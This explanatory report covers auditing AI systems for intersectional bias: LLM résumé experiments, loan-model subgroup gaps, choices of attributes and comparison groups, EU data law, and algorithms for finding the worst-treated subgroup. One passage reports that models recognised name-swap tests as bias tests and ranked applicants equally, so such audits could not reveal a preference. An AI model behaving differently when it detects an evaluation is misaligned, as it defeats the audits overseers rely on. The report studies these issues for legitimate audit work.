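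Rahul and colleagues then created 10,000 fictional people living in India, varying their gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Fourteen models rated each person on 82 items from personality and mental health questionnaires. Across the 13 open models, the new method flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs, or 3.0%. The common rule flagged 52, but only about nine pairs were flagged by both. Most of the pairs the common rule flagged as intersectional therefore reflected additive effects or noise, and it missed more than half of the pairs the new method found.

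In every model, the strongest interaction was between gender identity and sexual orientation. The effects on any one trait were small. A typical model assigned queer transgender people 0.28 points less anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. Rewording the questions weakened or removed this effect in most models, and only about half of the flagged pairs reappeared in a fresh sample of invented people.

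The 3.0% depends on how the researchers summarised the answers. The share rose to 7.5% when they treated each item separately instead of combining items into nine scales. It also depends on group size, because they excluded pairs with fewer than 50 people, including 47 combinations of caste and class. To cover this gap, they ran a more targeted experiment that changed only two labels in each description. Changing Brahmin to Dalit and rich to poor working class produced a larger interaction than a control pair of minor changes in 12 of the 13 open models. The main sample had not revealed this interaction because too few people in it had each combination.

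These are ratings of character and mood, not decisions about jobs or loans. Rahul and colleagues stress that an interaction is not the same as harm, and that a pair without an interaction may still fare badly.

### What separate tests of race and gender miss

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models, more than any other résumé experiment described here. They gave the models matched applications for 6,006 real job postings and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. For race, they gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white people. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for white names. Of the 13 models released from 2024 to 2026, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while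 most later models favoured women.

The evidence for a reversal across generations includes only one older model, although the newer models come from eight companies and their results mostly agree. Gao and colleagues suspect that later training meant to correct bias reversed its direction. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, offer the same explanation for their finding that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates.

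Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's racial gap exceeds the 1.6 percentage points found in a large field experiment with human employers. But GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applications, so its rate for Black names was still about 98% of its rate for white names. In an older field experiment they cite, employers called back white applicants 50% more often than Black applicants. Among the newer models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the widest gap, favouring women by 5.80 points. That is within a 10-point tolerance, but because the model accepted only a quarter of applications, its rate for men was about 79% of its rate for women, just below the four-fifths threshold.

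Gao and colleagues created names for all four combinations of race and gender but published only the separate gaps. In an experiment with four equally large groups, those two gaps always add up to the gap between Black women and white men, regardless of the interaction:

$$\underbrace{\left(\frac{BW+BM}{2}-\frac{WW+WM}{2}\right)}_{\text{race gap}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{BW+WW}{2}-\frac{BM+WM}{2}\right)}_{\text{gender gap}}=BW-WM$$

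Here $BW$ is the average outcome for Black women, $WM$ for white men, and so on. In An and colleagues' experiment, the race gap (−0.074) and the gender gap (0.452) add up to 0.378, which matches the measured 0.379 between Black women and white men apart from rounding. An auditor who had only these two gaps and assumed that they add would be right about Black women, but would place white women 0.452 points ahead of white men instead of 0.223, and Black men 0.074 points behind instead of 0.303. The auditor would therefore miss most of the penalty for Black men, the group that the model treated worst.

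The same thing could be happening in the models for which Gao and colleagues found no racial gap. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b approved only one member of the pair in 2,803 cases, the white name in 1,382 and the Black name in 1,421. These nearly cancel, leaving a gap of −0.16 points. But those cases make up about 45% of the model's approvals, so an approved applicant would often have been rejected under the other name.

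It is impossible to tell from the published counts whether these disagreements follow a pattern. If half the pairs were men, and the model had favoured white names only among men and Black names only among women, the race gap would be almost 12 points for each gender, in opposite directions, and the total would still be −0.16. Nothing suggests a split that extreme, and the disagreements may come from individual names or from randomness in the model. Gao and colleagues could check without running the models again. Splitting the 24,024 pairs evenly by gender would double the margin of error, to between about 0.4 and 1 percentage point for most models, which is precise enough to rule out a large interaction.

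### Six groups and a nameless résumé

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) did report results for combined groups. Webster submitted three fictitious résumés to 13 versions of eight chatbots under Black, Hispanic and white names for each sex, and compared the scores with those of the same résumés without names. The résumés were for a strong finance candidate, a reasonable human resources (HR) candidate, and an unqualified candidate for a senior post in fraud prevention.

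The results have no common direction. These are the average changes from the nameless HR résumé, in points out of 100, for two versions of Google's Gemini:

| | Black women | Black men | Hispanic women | Hispanic men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −3.3 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.0 | −6.4 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.8 | −1.6 |

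Webster found a significant interaction between race and gender in both versions of the model, which came from the same company and were tested on the same résumé. Among Black and white names, the interaction for Black women had opposite signs, at −10.2 points in the first version and +5.0 in the second. White men were the outlying group in the first version, and Black men were in the second.

Much of this may be due to chance. Three résumés and 13 models allow 39 tests for an interaction between race and gender, and about two would be significant at the 5% level even if there were no interaction. The two Gemini results, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.029, are too weak to rule out chance given 39 tests. Their published degrees of freedom also imply 108 scores per result, but submitting 18 names three times gives only 54.

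The nameless résumé is also a questionable baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the fraud résumé 8 to 24 points lower for all six groups than it did without a name. All six groups look penalised against that baseline, although most of the drop comes from having any name at all. Comparing the groups with each other would show a narrower disparity, in which white women lost much less than the others.

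Equal scores do not always indicate fairness. The free version of xAI's Grok 3 gave every group the same average score as the nameless résumé for the finance and HR jobs. When Webster then tested the résumés on jobs they did not fit, Grok scored the HR and fraud candidates at 92 for the HR job and the finance candidate at 89. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the HR candidate at 83, the fraud candidate at 61 and the finance candidate at 24. Grok's equal scores on the first test therefore seem to reflect a failure to assess the candidates.

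### When the test moves the result

An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher, while Gao and colleagues found that it answered yes more often for men. The two experiments used different résumés, names and jobs, and one asked for a score while the other asked for a decision. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a similar conflict between two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but found discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

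In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) kept the materials constant and varied the form of the question. They gave five models 12 profiles from each of three fields: hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The profiles appeared under 40 names, five for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them four at a time. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find that reversal in 40,726 requests, and none of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

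The order of the list did affect the rankings. The first of four candidates gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The paper's title overstates this result, because the estimates are too uncertain to establish which effect is larger. The result still matters for effects as small as those in An and colleagues' experiment, because if Black men had happened to come first less often, the effect of their position could have been mistaken for bias.

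Vohra and Ravikiran caught a similar mistake in their own work. When they tested different wordings, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names under one wording. The schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Experiments are supposed to exclude such composition effects, but this one arose because names and applications were not fully crossed in that part of the study.

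Models can also notice that someone is testing them. When four applications differed only in the race suggested by the name, the models ranked them all equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The models also ranked the applications equally every time when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a racial preference, but such a test can't reveal one either. When the applications also differed in quality, the models never ranked them all equally and mentioned a bias test in only 2% of cases.

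The names in this experiment would have allowed a test of interaction across eight groups, but Vohra and Ravikiran tested race and gender only separately. Opposite racial gaps among men and women could therefore have cancelled out in this experiment too. No experiment described here has measured the interaction between race and gender in hiring decisions by 2026 models.

### Names as stand-ins for people

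A name can suggest social class, region or a foreign background as well as race and gender. Webster cites research showing that people perceive names as less strongly Black when they are common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. If the names chosen for Black men suggest a lower social class than those chosen for Black women, an apparent interaction between race and gender may be an effect of class.

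Small sets of names make this worse. Webster used three first names for each combination of race and sex. If a model scores one of those names 9 points lower because of an odd association, the group's average falls by 3 points, which produces a 3-point interaction between race and sex. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reduces the risk by using 40 first names for each of eight groups and the same surnames for men and women within a racial group. Its labels, such as "Black female", refer to what a name signals, not to a real applicant's identity.

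Names also can't convey most of the attributes in the Spanish loan records, such as marriage or children. Experimenters would have to add these to the text of an application, where they might look out of place and reveal that the application is a test. None of the résumé experiments described here combined age with marital status or children.

The tasks are also simpler than real screening. An and colleagues used standardised résumés for entry-level jobs, and Gao and colleagues required a one-word answer without reasoning. Employers may give a model more information, use it to rank candidates, or have a recruiter check its choices, any of which could widen or narrow a gap.

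Changing a name or label tests only whether it affects a system's output, so the test can miss discrimination that works through other data. Kim and colleagues' credit model did not use borrowers' age, marital status or number of children as inputs. Changing one of these in a borrower's file, with the bank records left the same, would not have changed any decision. The experiment would therefore have found no effect and no interaction, despite the gaps for young married people and young parents.

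## Choosing the attributes and forming the groups

Relabelling borrowers would not reveal gaps like those in the Spanish model, so an auditor has to compare the outcomes of real people. To do this, the auditor chooses the attributes, divides them into categories, combines the categories into subgroups, and picks a group to compare each subgroup with. Any of these choices can turn a failed check into a passed one.

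### Which attributes to include

If Kim and colleagues had known only their borrowers' sex and age, the widest gap between people who differ in one of the two would have been 0.014, between young and older men, and the audit would have found nothing wrong. Adding marital status reveals the gap of −0.151 for young married people. The other five failures appear only when the audit includes number of children or single parenthood. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers sex, age and marital status but not parenthood, so an auditor who tested only the attributes it covers would have found one of the six failures.

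Kim and colleagues chose the family attributes based on social research, citing evidence that single parents often face financial hardship, discrimination by landlords and employers, and a lack of affordable childcare. Such research helps auditors decide where to look, but it can also influence how they interpret the results. In their discussion, Kim and colleagues include young single people among the disadvantaged, although their table shows this group doing slightly better than older single people (+0.023). The largest gap was for young married people, a group that research on single parents would not have suggested checking.

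Income is harder to classify. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating marital status as a sensitive attribute and annual income as a legitimate input to a loan decision. Serban (2024), in *Intersectional Bias in Public Datasets*, counts income and education as sensitive wherever they expose people to unjust treatment. How income is classified can change what an audit finds. Suppose a lender approves 80% of high earners and 50% of low earners, whatever their age, and that a quarter of young applicants and three quarters of older ones are high earners. An auditor who ignores income finds that the approval rate for young applicants is 15 percentage points lower. One who accepts income as a legitimate reason compares applicants with similar incomes and finds no gap between age groups. One who treats income as sensitive finds a gap of 30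 points between high and low earners.

People outside the field disagree about this too. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), seven participants judging a credit model wanted to divide applicants by features such as employment, savings and job, which they considered objective. One participant objected that such features often correlate with age. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 20 participants often chose different fairness measures for different features. One wanted equal true positive rates for foreign workers but equal selection rates across genders among otherwise comparable applicants. Those answers don't determine which measure applies to women who are foreign workers, so an auditor who consults the people affected should ask about combinations directly.

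### Where to cut

Kim and colleagues divided borrowers at age 25 because a 2009 study by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders had found the most discrimination at that cut. A different cut may reveal more in Spain. If a lender approves 60% of applicants under 22 and 80% of everyone else, a cut at 22 shows a gap of 0.20. If a quarter of the applicants under 25 are under 22, a cut at 25 shows a gap of only 0.05. The "older" group in Spain also has no upper age limit, so any disadvantage for pensioners would be hidden in the group's average and would make the young look better by comparison.

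Merging categories can hide a gap or do no harm, and the Spanish data contain an example of each. Compared with single people without children, the gap is −0.065 for single people with one or two children and −0.123 for those with three or more. Because only 5% of single parents have three or more children, combining the two groups would give a gap of about −0.068, and the failure for the larger families would become a pass. Among young people, the two gaps are −0.140 and −0.144, so merging the categories would hide no disparity and would include the 36 people whose own figure was too uncertain to use.

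Kim and colleagues left 2,542 widowed borrowers out of their comparisons by marital status because they made up less than 2% of the total, but kept the 36 young people with three or more children and 115 young divorced people. Subtracting the published subgroups from the totals shows that 75% of the widowed borrowers were women, 69% had children, and only 13 were under 25. The test set is 30% of all 129,457 borrowers, so the model apparently scored widowed borrowers too, and the researchers excluded them only from these comparisons. About 763 of them should be in the test set, enough to measure their gap to within about 0.03, compared with 0.07 for young married people.

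The widowed also disappear into the wrong side of another comparison. Like the divorced parents, the 1,757 widowed parents count as "not single parents".

Merging the widowed with the divorced would have kept the widowed in the audit but could still have hidden a problem. The widowed would make up about 14% of the merged group. Even if their gap were −0.30, the merged group's gap would be about −0.098, just inside the tolerance.

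Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, recommend evaluating a system on the finest groups available, with error bars for the small ones, and reporting results for the larger group alongside. They treat the choice of training labels as a separate question. Using US Census data, they trained several models with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders labeled as one group, two groups, or more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. Training on the finest labels did not always produce the smallest gaps between the finest groups. This may be because a model overfits tiny groups, or because some groups are similar enough to share a label.

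The category "Other" can describe a real group, so it shouldn't be merged or dropped automatically. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that 97% of the people who chose "Other" as their race in the 2000 US census also identified as Hispanic. They tried keeping "Other" separate, moving each member to the racial group of the most similar person, and leaving the group out of training. Keeping it separate was often the most accurate choice for predicting employment, but no method was consistently best for predicting income.

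Data about one group can sometimes stand in for data about another. Wang and colleagues trained models on one combination of race and sex at a time and tested them on Black women, using a score where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When the models predicted income, the scores ranged only from 75 to 77. When they predicted travel time to work, the model trained on Black women scored 67 and the one trained on white men scored 59. An auditor can't assume that a model trained mostly on data from other groups will work equally well for a small subgroup, or that it will do worse.

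### How to cross the attributes

Half of the 72 combinations of all five Spanish attributes are impossible, because marital status and number of children determine who counts as a single parent. Dropping the single-parent label leaves four attributes, with 2, 2, 3 and 3 values.

| Way of crossing | Subgroups | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of attributes | 4 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 37 | about 20,600 |
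| All full combinations | 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 | about 3,500 |

The number of subgroups is almost the same, but each borrower belongs to six pairs and only one full combination, so the pairs are much larger. Some full combinations are also smaller than average. The 36 young people with three or more children would be split across six full combinations, leaving about two people from each in the test set.

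Checking pairs of attributes can still miss a gap that depends on three. Suppose three traits are independent, half of applicants have each one, and a lender approves only people who have an odd number of them. It then approves exactly half of every subgroup defined by two traits, but all or none of every subgroup defined by three. Real lenders are unlikely to follow such a rule, but a milder gap, say for young single mothers, could look smaller in every two-attribute subgroup because it is averaged with other people's results.

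A planned shortlist is a compromise that covers all pairs of attributes, plus a few larger combinations where the auditor has reason to suspect a disparity. *Fair Enough?* (2023) leaves open which combinations to prioritize when assessing all of them is unrealistic. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that measured rates become meaningless when there are many small groups, and that some metrics handle this by lowering the standard of fairness for those groups. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023), by contrast, warns that auditors who choose only the subgroups that are easy to compute reinforce the gerrymandering they set out to find, and it calls for people from different groups to take part in the choice.

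Serban uses an algorithm to rank the attributes by their risk of discrimination, then combines only the top ones in pairs. This keeps the list short, but a ranking that considers one attribute at a time could discard an attribute that matters in combination with others. In the Spanish results, age has the smallest gap of the five attributes when each is checked alone, yet five of the six failures concern young people. Automated searches that examine combinations directly avoid this problem.

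The report should keep the single-attribute results no matter how the auditor crosses the attributes. *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (2023) points out that replacing several attributes with one combined variable makes it hard to trace an effect back to any one of them.

### Whom to compare with

Whether young single parents in Spain pass or fail the audit depends on the comparison group. The table uses the published gaps by age and single parenthood, and the middle two rows are calculated from them.

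| Young single parents compared with | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Older single parents | −0.050 | Pass |
| Everyone else | about −0.105 | Fail |
| Older people who are not single parents | −0.111 | Fail |
| Young people who are not single parents | −0.121 | Fail |

All four rows describe the same decisions. Young single parents pass when compared with older single parents because older single parents are 0.061 behind other older people. An auditor needs both this comparison, which isolates the effect of age among single parents, and the one in the last row, which isolates the effect of single parenthood among the young. Kim and colleagues compared young married people with older married people but never with young single people, so their largest gap shows the effect of age among married people but not the effect of marriage among the young.

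The last row is also the comparison with the most favoured of the four subgroups. This standard is demanding, but the most favoured subgroup may be small and rank first by chance. Comparing only the best- and worst-treated subgroups also ignores everyone in between. As Wang and colleagues note, true positive rates of 10%, 20% and 80% produce the same gap as 10%, 60% and 80%.

Comparing each group with the overall average has a different flaw, because the largest group dominates the average. If 90% of applicants belong to a group with an approval rate of 70% and the rest to a group with a rate of 50%, the average is 68%. The majority's rate is 2 points above the average, while the minority's is 18 points below it. Comparing each group with everyone else avoids this, since the gap is then 20 points for both groups.

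Wang and colleagues prefer that auditors have a reason for each pair of groups they compare, as social scientists do when they compare working-class women with working-class men. They also object to always using white men as the reference, because this treats the dominant group as the norm. They add that the usual metrics ignore history, since swapping the labels "Black female" and "white male" would not change the result. The title of *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) expresses the same objection.

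One of their experiments supports naming some pairs in advance. They trained models to predict income and compared true positive rates across four combinations of race and sex. Without correction, the widest gap was 13.9 points. Four of five fairness methods reduced it to between 2.8 and 6.7 points, but the subgroup with the lowest share of high earners in the data still ranked third or fourth on average, and the subgroup with the highest share still ranked at or near the top. A 3-point gap is small in one model, but if every lender's model ranks the groups in the same order, the same people are at a slight disadvantage each time they apply.

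### When nobody recorded the attribute

Auditors sometimes estimate missing attributes from names and addresses, as the US online lender studied by Coots and colleagues did. Errors compound when attributes are combined. Suppose 80% of the people labelled Black are Black, 95% of those labelled female are women, and the errors are independent. Then only 76% of the people labelled as Black women are Black women. If the lender treats the mislabelled people like everyone else, the audit measures a true gap of 0.13 as just under 0.10, and the lender passes.

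The errors may also be systematic. Addresses reveal most about race in segregated neighbourhoods, so a group inferred from addresses will over-represent their residents, and auditors can mistake a penalty on the neighbourhood for a penalty on race. Inference also intrudes on privacy, because it attaches a guess about ethnicity to an identifiable person who never disclosed their ethnicity.

Asking people is usually more accurate, but forms often require multiracial and non-binary people to pick a category that doesn't fit. Others decline to answer, perhaps because they expect discrimination, and their absence can bias the result. Missing answers affect combined groups more. If 70% of applicants answer each of two questions, and answering one is independent of answering the other, the auditor can place only 49% of them in a combined group. Asking after the decision and withholding the answers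 from whoever makes it removes one reason to refuse.

A third option is to let an algorithm cluster people by similarities in their other data. This may show that the system treats a cluster badly, but not who is in it. A cluster with many refusals might consist of low-income renters of every race. Clustering requires no sensitive records, but a cluster that closely matches an ethnic group still reveals its members' ethnicity. Wang and colleagues discuss a proposal to discover "race-like" categories this way, and urge extreme caution about any such relabelling. Without human oversight, an algorithm could assign a non-binary person to a gender that isn't theirs.

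### What EU law allows

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health, so an audit by ethnicity needs a special legal basis. An audit like the Spanish one needs only an ordinary legal basis, because sex, age, marital status and number of children are not special categories.

The EU's AI Act originally provided that basis only to developers of high-risk AI systems who were looking for bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). The use of special-category data must be strictly necessary, a standard that the EU's data protection authorities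 had asked legislators to keep, as the National Law Review reported. It must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
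- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions make subgroup audits harder. Auditing small subgroups may require several years of records, which the deletion rule could prevent an organisation from accumulating. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out handing the records directly to an outside auditor, although New York's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor.

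The law allows the newly included organisations to check for bias but doesn't require them to. Developers of high-risk systems, however, must look for bias and correct it. For the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, that duty applies from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

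### A procedure for the auditor

1. List who could be harmed and how, with help from the people affected. Include attributes the law doesn't protect. Where a feature such as income is disputed, plan to report results with and without adjusting for it.
2. Remove any attribute that the others fully determine.
3. Fix the categories before looking at outcomes. For age, plan at least one alternative cut. Publish the size of every category merged or dropped.
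4. Check each attribute alone, then all pairs, then a written shortlist of larger combinations with a reason for each.
5. Compare each subgroup with people who differ from it in one attribute, for every attribute in the combination, and with everyone else.
6. If an attribute is missing, confirm the legal basis and ask people directly if possible. If the audit relies on inferred labels, estimate their error rate for the combined groups.
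7. Report the number of people behind each gap and its margin of error, and mark a comparison as undecided if it is too imprecise to pass or fail.

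## Searching for the worst-treated subgroup and scoring the result

An auditor with only a few attributes doesn't need a shortlist, because a computer can check every combination. The four Spanish attributes that remain after dropping single parenthood give 143 subgroups, including those defined by only some of the attributes. But 20 yes/no attributes give about 3.5 billion. With that many, auditors search for the worst-treated subgroup without examining all the others. They first have to decide what "worst" means, because a large gap that affects ten people is hard to compare with a small gap that affects ten thousand.

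### Gap times size

Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap by the size. They take the difference between a subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate, multiply it by the subgroup's share of the population, and require the result to stay within a limit $\gamma$ for every subgroup $g$:

$$P(g)\,\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g)\bigr| \le \gamma$$

The invented lender approves 64.35% of all applicants but only 38.75% of young married applicants, who make up 4% of the total. Their share-weighted gap is 0.04 × 0.256 = 0.0102. The next highest score is 0.0089, for married people as a whole. Multiplying 0.0102 by the 2,000 applicants gives about 20, which is how many more young married people the lender would have to approve to bring them up to the overall rate.

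A second version of the definition uses false positive rates, so the share includes only subgroup members who do not merit the favourable decision.

Both versions need a list of the groups that count. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misjudged, so if every possible group counted, every imperfect model would fail. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can pick out from the sensitive attributes.

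### Finding a violation by predicting decisions

The search for the worst subgroup turns out to be a prediction problem. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants, and an auditor tries to guess its decisions from the applicants' sensitive attributes alone. Guessing "approved" every time is right 50% of the time. Now suppose one subgroup makes up 10% of applicants and has a selection rate of 20%, a gap of 0.30. Guessing "refused" for its members and "approved" for everyone else is right 56% of the time. In general, the accuracy of such a rule is

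$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2 \times \text{share} \times \text{gap}$$

Finding the subgroup with the largest share-weighted gap is therefore the same problem as finding the best guessing rule, and if no rule beats a coin flip, no subgroup has a gap.

Unless the model approves exactly half of the people, the auditor has to give the two decisions different weights. For the invented lender, each refused person counts as +0.6435 (the overall selection rate) and each approved person as −0.3565. The 49 refused and 31 approved young married people add up to 49 × 0.6435 − 31 × 0.3565 = 20.5, the same 20 people as before. Standard learning algorithms can look for the group with the highest total, because they already handle problems where some errors count more than others. Running the search again with the signs reversed finds the group the model favours most.

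Kearns and colleagues prove that the two problems are equally hard, apart from a factor of about two in the size of the violation that the auditor can be sure of finding. Computer scientists already knew that this kind of learning is intractable in the worst case, even for rules as simple as "young and married and female". So, under standard assumptions, no auditing algorithm can find the violation in every dataset within a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if a lender approves only people with an odd number of three traits, as in the earlier example, a search that adds one trait at a time finds no gap until it adds the third.

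Regression and other common methods predict well on most real data, though they can fail in the worst case, so they should also find most real violations. An auditor who uses them can trust a violation the search finds, but can't conclude from a failed search that there is none.

### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues also used the search to train fairer models, by setting up a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor. The learner first trains a model for accuracy alone. The auditor then looks for the subgroup with the largest share-weighted gap and, if the gap exceeds the limit, adds a penalty for it. The learner trains a new model that takes the penalties so far into account, the auditor searches again, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds. The final system assigns each new case to one of these models at random, so two applicants with identical files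 could get different decisions.

They proved that if both players solve their learning problems perfectly, one version of the game gets, in a reasonable number of rounds, close to the most accurate mixture that stays within the limit. Their experiment used a simpler version that is only guaranteed to get there eventually, and both players used ordinary linear regression.

In the 2018 experiment, the learner trained a model to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime, meaning the top 30%. It used 122 features of each community, mostly from the 1990 census and from police and crime surveys of the 1990s. The auditor used 18 of these features, such as the percentage of residents in each racial group, to search for groups of communities that the model wrongly labelled high-crime unusually often or rarely. Most runs stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds.

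Labelling every community low-crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The most accurate mixture was wrong about 12% of the time and had a share-weighted gap of 0.025. Removing the gap entirely raised the error to about 21%, halving the improvement over labelling every community low-crime. Kearns and colleagues found a smooth range of compromises in between.

The experiment showed that the method could work on real data, but it provides little evidence about intersectional subgroups of people. Its groups consist of places, and a weighted sum of 18 percentages defines each group, so one group can include quite different communities. All the measurements also used the training data, and "no gap" means only that linear regression didn't find one.

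### Comparing a subgroup with its counterpart

Zhang and Neill's *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) began a different line of work by introducing Bias Scan, which looks for the subgroup whose predicted risks differ most from its members' actual outcomes. Kearns and colleagues objected that Bias Scan searches all possible subgroups and so risks finding patterns that are only noise. It also compares a subgroup's outcomes only with the predictions for that subgroup, so it doesn't test whether Black women do worse than other women.

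Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2026), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, extend it to make that comparison. Their method, Conditional Bias Scan, starts from a protected class that the auditor chooses, such as Black defendants, and from a fairness criterion, either separation or sufficiency. It then takes four steps:

1. Give more weight to people outside the class who resemble its members in their other recorded attributes.
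2. Use these people to estimate what result each member of the class would have had if membership made no difference.
3. Search for the subgroup of the class whose actual results depart furthest from the estimates.
4. Repeat the search on data in which membership has no effect, to see how large a departure chance alone produces.

The search in the third step begins with a random subgroup and changes one attribute at a time to raise the subgroup's score. Subgroups may combine several values of an attribute, such as two of five age bands. Five values can form 31 sets, but the scoring formula lets the algorithm find the highest-scoring set after checking at most nine. When no change to any attribute improves the score, the search starts again from another random subgroup. Many restarts make the search likely to find the worst-treated subgroup, but they don't guarantee it.

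In the 2023 version of the paper, Boxer and colleagues applied the scan to COMPAS, the risk tool used by US courts. They measured the false positive rate, which is the share of defendants who did not reoffend but whom COMPAS had rated high-risk. With Black defendants as the protected class, the scan picked out Black men, whose rate was 44%, against 19% for other men. For race alone the figures were 42% and 20%. The subgroup gap of 25 points is only slightly wider than the racial gap of 22, so a single-attribute check would have found nearly all of this disparity.

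The results for age are better evidence of a hidden gap. Overall, a given COMPAS score meant about the same risk for defendants under 25 as for older ones. But among men with at most five prior offences, the older ones reoffended less often than younger ones with similar scores. COMPAS therefore overstated the risk of these older men relative to the younger ones, which a check of sufficiency by age alone would have missed. The number of prior offences is not a sensitive attribute, so this is an intersectional subgroup (older men) further restricted by criminal history.

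Boxer and colleagues also tested the scan on 100 partly artificial datasets in which they planted a bias against a known subgroup. The scan recovered the subgroup more accurately than GerryFair, the software that implements the method of Kearns and colleagues, but this advantage disappeared in some tests when the bias covered the whole protected class. The tests overall favour the scan somewhat, because the planted bias had exactly the form that its scoring formula assumes.

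The choice of criterion also affects whether a scan reports a bias. When the researchers raised a subgroup's true and predicted risk by the same amount, scans for separation reported a bias even though the predictions were as accurate as before, while scans for sufficiency did not. The gap for young married borrowers in Spain could likewise reflect a difference in true risk rather than less accurate predictions.

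The accuracy of the method's estimates also depends on the models used to produce them, and the estimates adjust for every variable in the dataset. If police arrest Black men more readily, adjusting for prior arrests can hide part of the disparity. The 2026 version adds a model trained on the German Credit data, and Boxer and colleagues again found statistically significant intersectional biases in it.

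### Generating candidate subgroups

Both methods so far report one subgroup at a time. An auditor may prefer a long list of subgroups that the model might treat badly, including combinations of attributes that are missing from the data. *Intersectional Unfairness Discovery* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to produce such a list. The network first learns to imitate the combinations found in the data. A second network learns to estimate how badly the audited model predicts for any combination. The researchers then retrain the first network to produce combinations for which that estimate is high, with a reward for variety so that it doesn't keep repeating the same few.

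They tested it on about 200,000 photographs of faces with 20 yes/no attributes and on online comments labelled with 25 attributes, such as the religion or disability that a comment mentions. On both, the network found far more combinations with high error than a search through a decision tree, which kept returning to a few branches. It also did better on combinations they had held back from training. They then turned combinations that appeared nowhere in the data into prompts for Meta's LLaMA and the image generator Midjourney, and the results were often biased.

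A high error means only that the model predicts badly for a combination of attributes, not that it treats people with that combination worse than others. The error may also be due to chance if the combination has only one or two photographs. Twenty yes/no attributes have just over a million full combinations, and at least four fifths of them have no photographs at all. The method is most useful for suggesting where to collect more data.

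Image generators can also supply the missing cases. *Scalable Intersectional Bias Auditing in Vision-Language Models through Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, by Bin, Choi and colleagues, audits models that process both pictures and text by combining generated images with a technique from software testing. The technique selects a small set of test cases that covers all combinations of a few attributes at a time.

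### Searching with a guarantee

Unlike these searches, the method in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) can prove that it has found the worst subgroup. It compares each subgroup's share of the approved applicants with its share of the refused ones. The largest difference is the maximum subgroup discrepancy. In the invented example, young married people are 31 of the 1,287 approved applicants (2.4%) and 49 of the 713 refused ones (6.9%), a difference of 0.045.

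The method is mixed-integer optimisation, in which some variables can take only whole values. Here those variables record which attribute values define the subgroup. The solver saves time by ruling out many subgroups at once. For instance, if a group contains only 20 refused applicants, no subgroup within it can have over 20 fewer approvals than it would at the overall selection rate. Once the solver has found a subgroup with a larger shortfall, it can skip all of these. When none of the remaining subgroups could have a larger shortfall than the worst one found so far, the solver has proved that this one is the worst overall.

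The researchers also prove that the sample needed to estimate the discrepancy grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of subgroups grows exponentially. With ten yes/no attributes and 100,000 people in each of the two samples, their formula still allows an error of up to 0.044 at 95% confidence, almost as large as the discrepancy for young married people. The formula is very cautious, and real errors are usually much smaller. But it limits the error in the subgroup's share of approvals and refusals, and even when that error is small, the error in the subgroup's own selection rate can be large.

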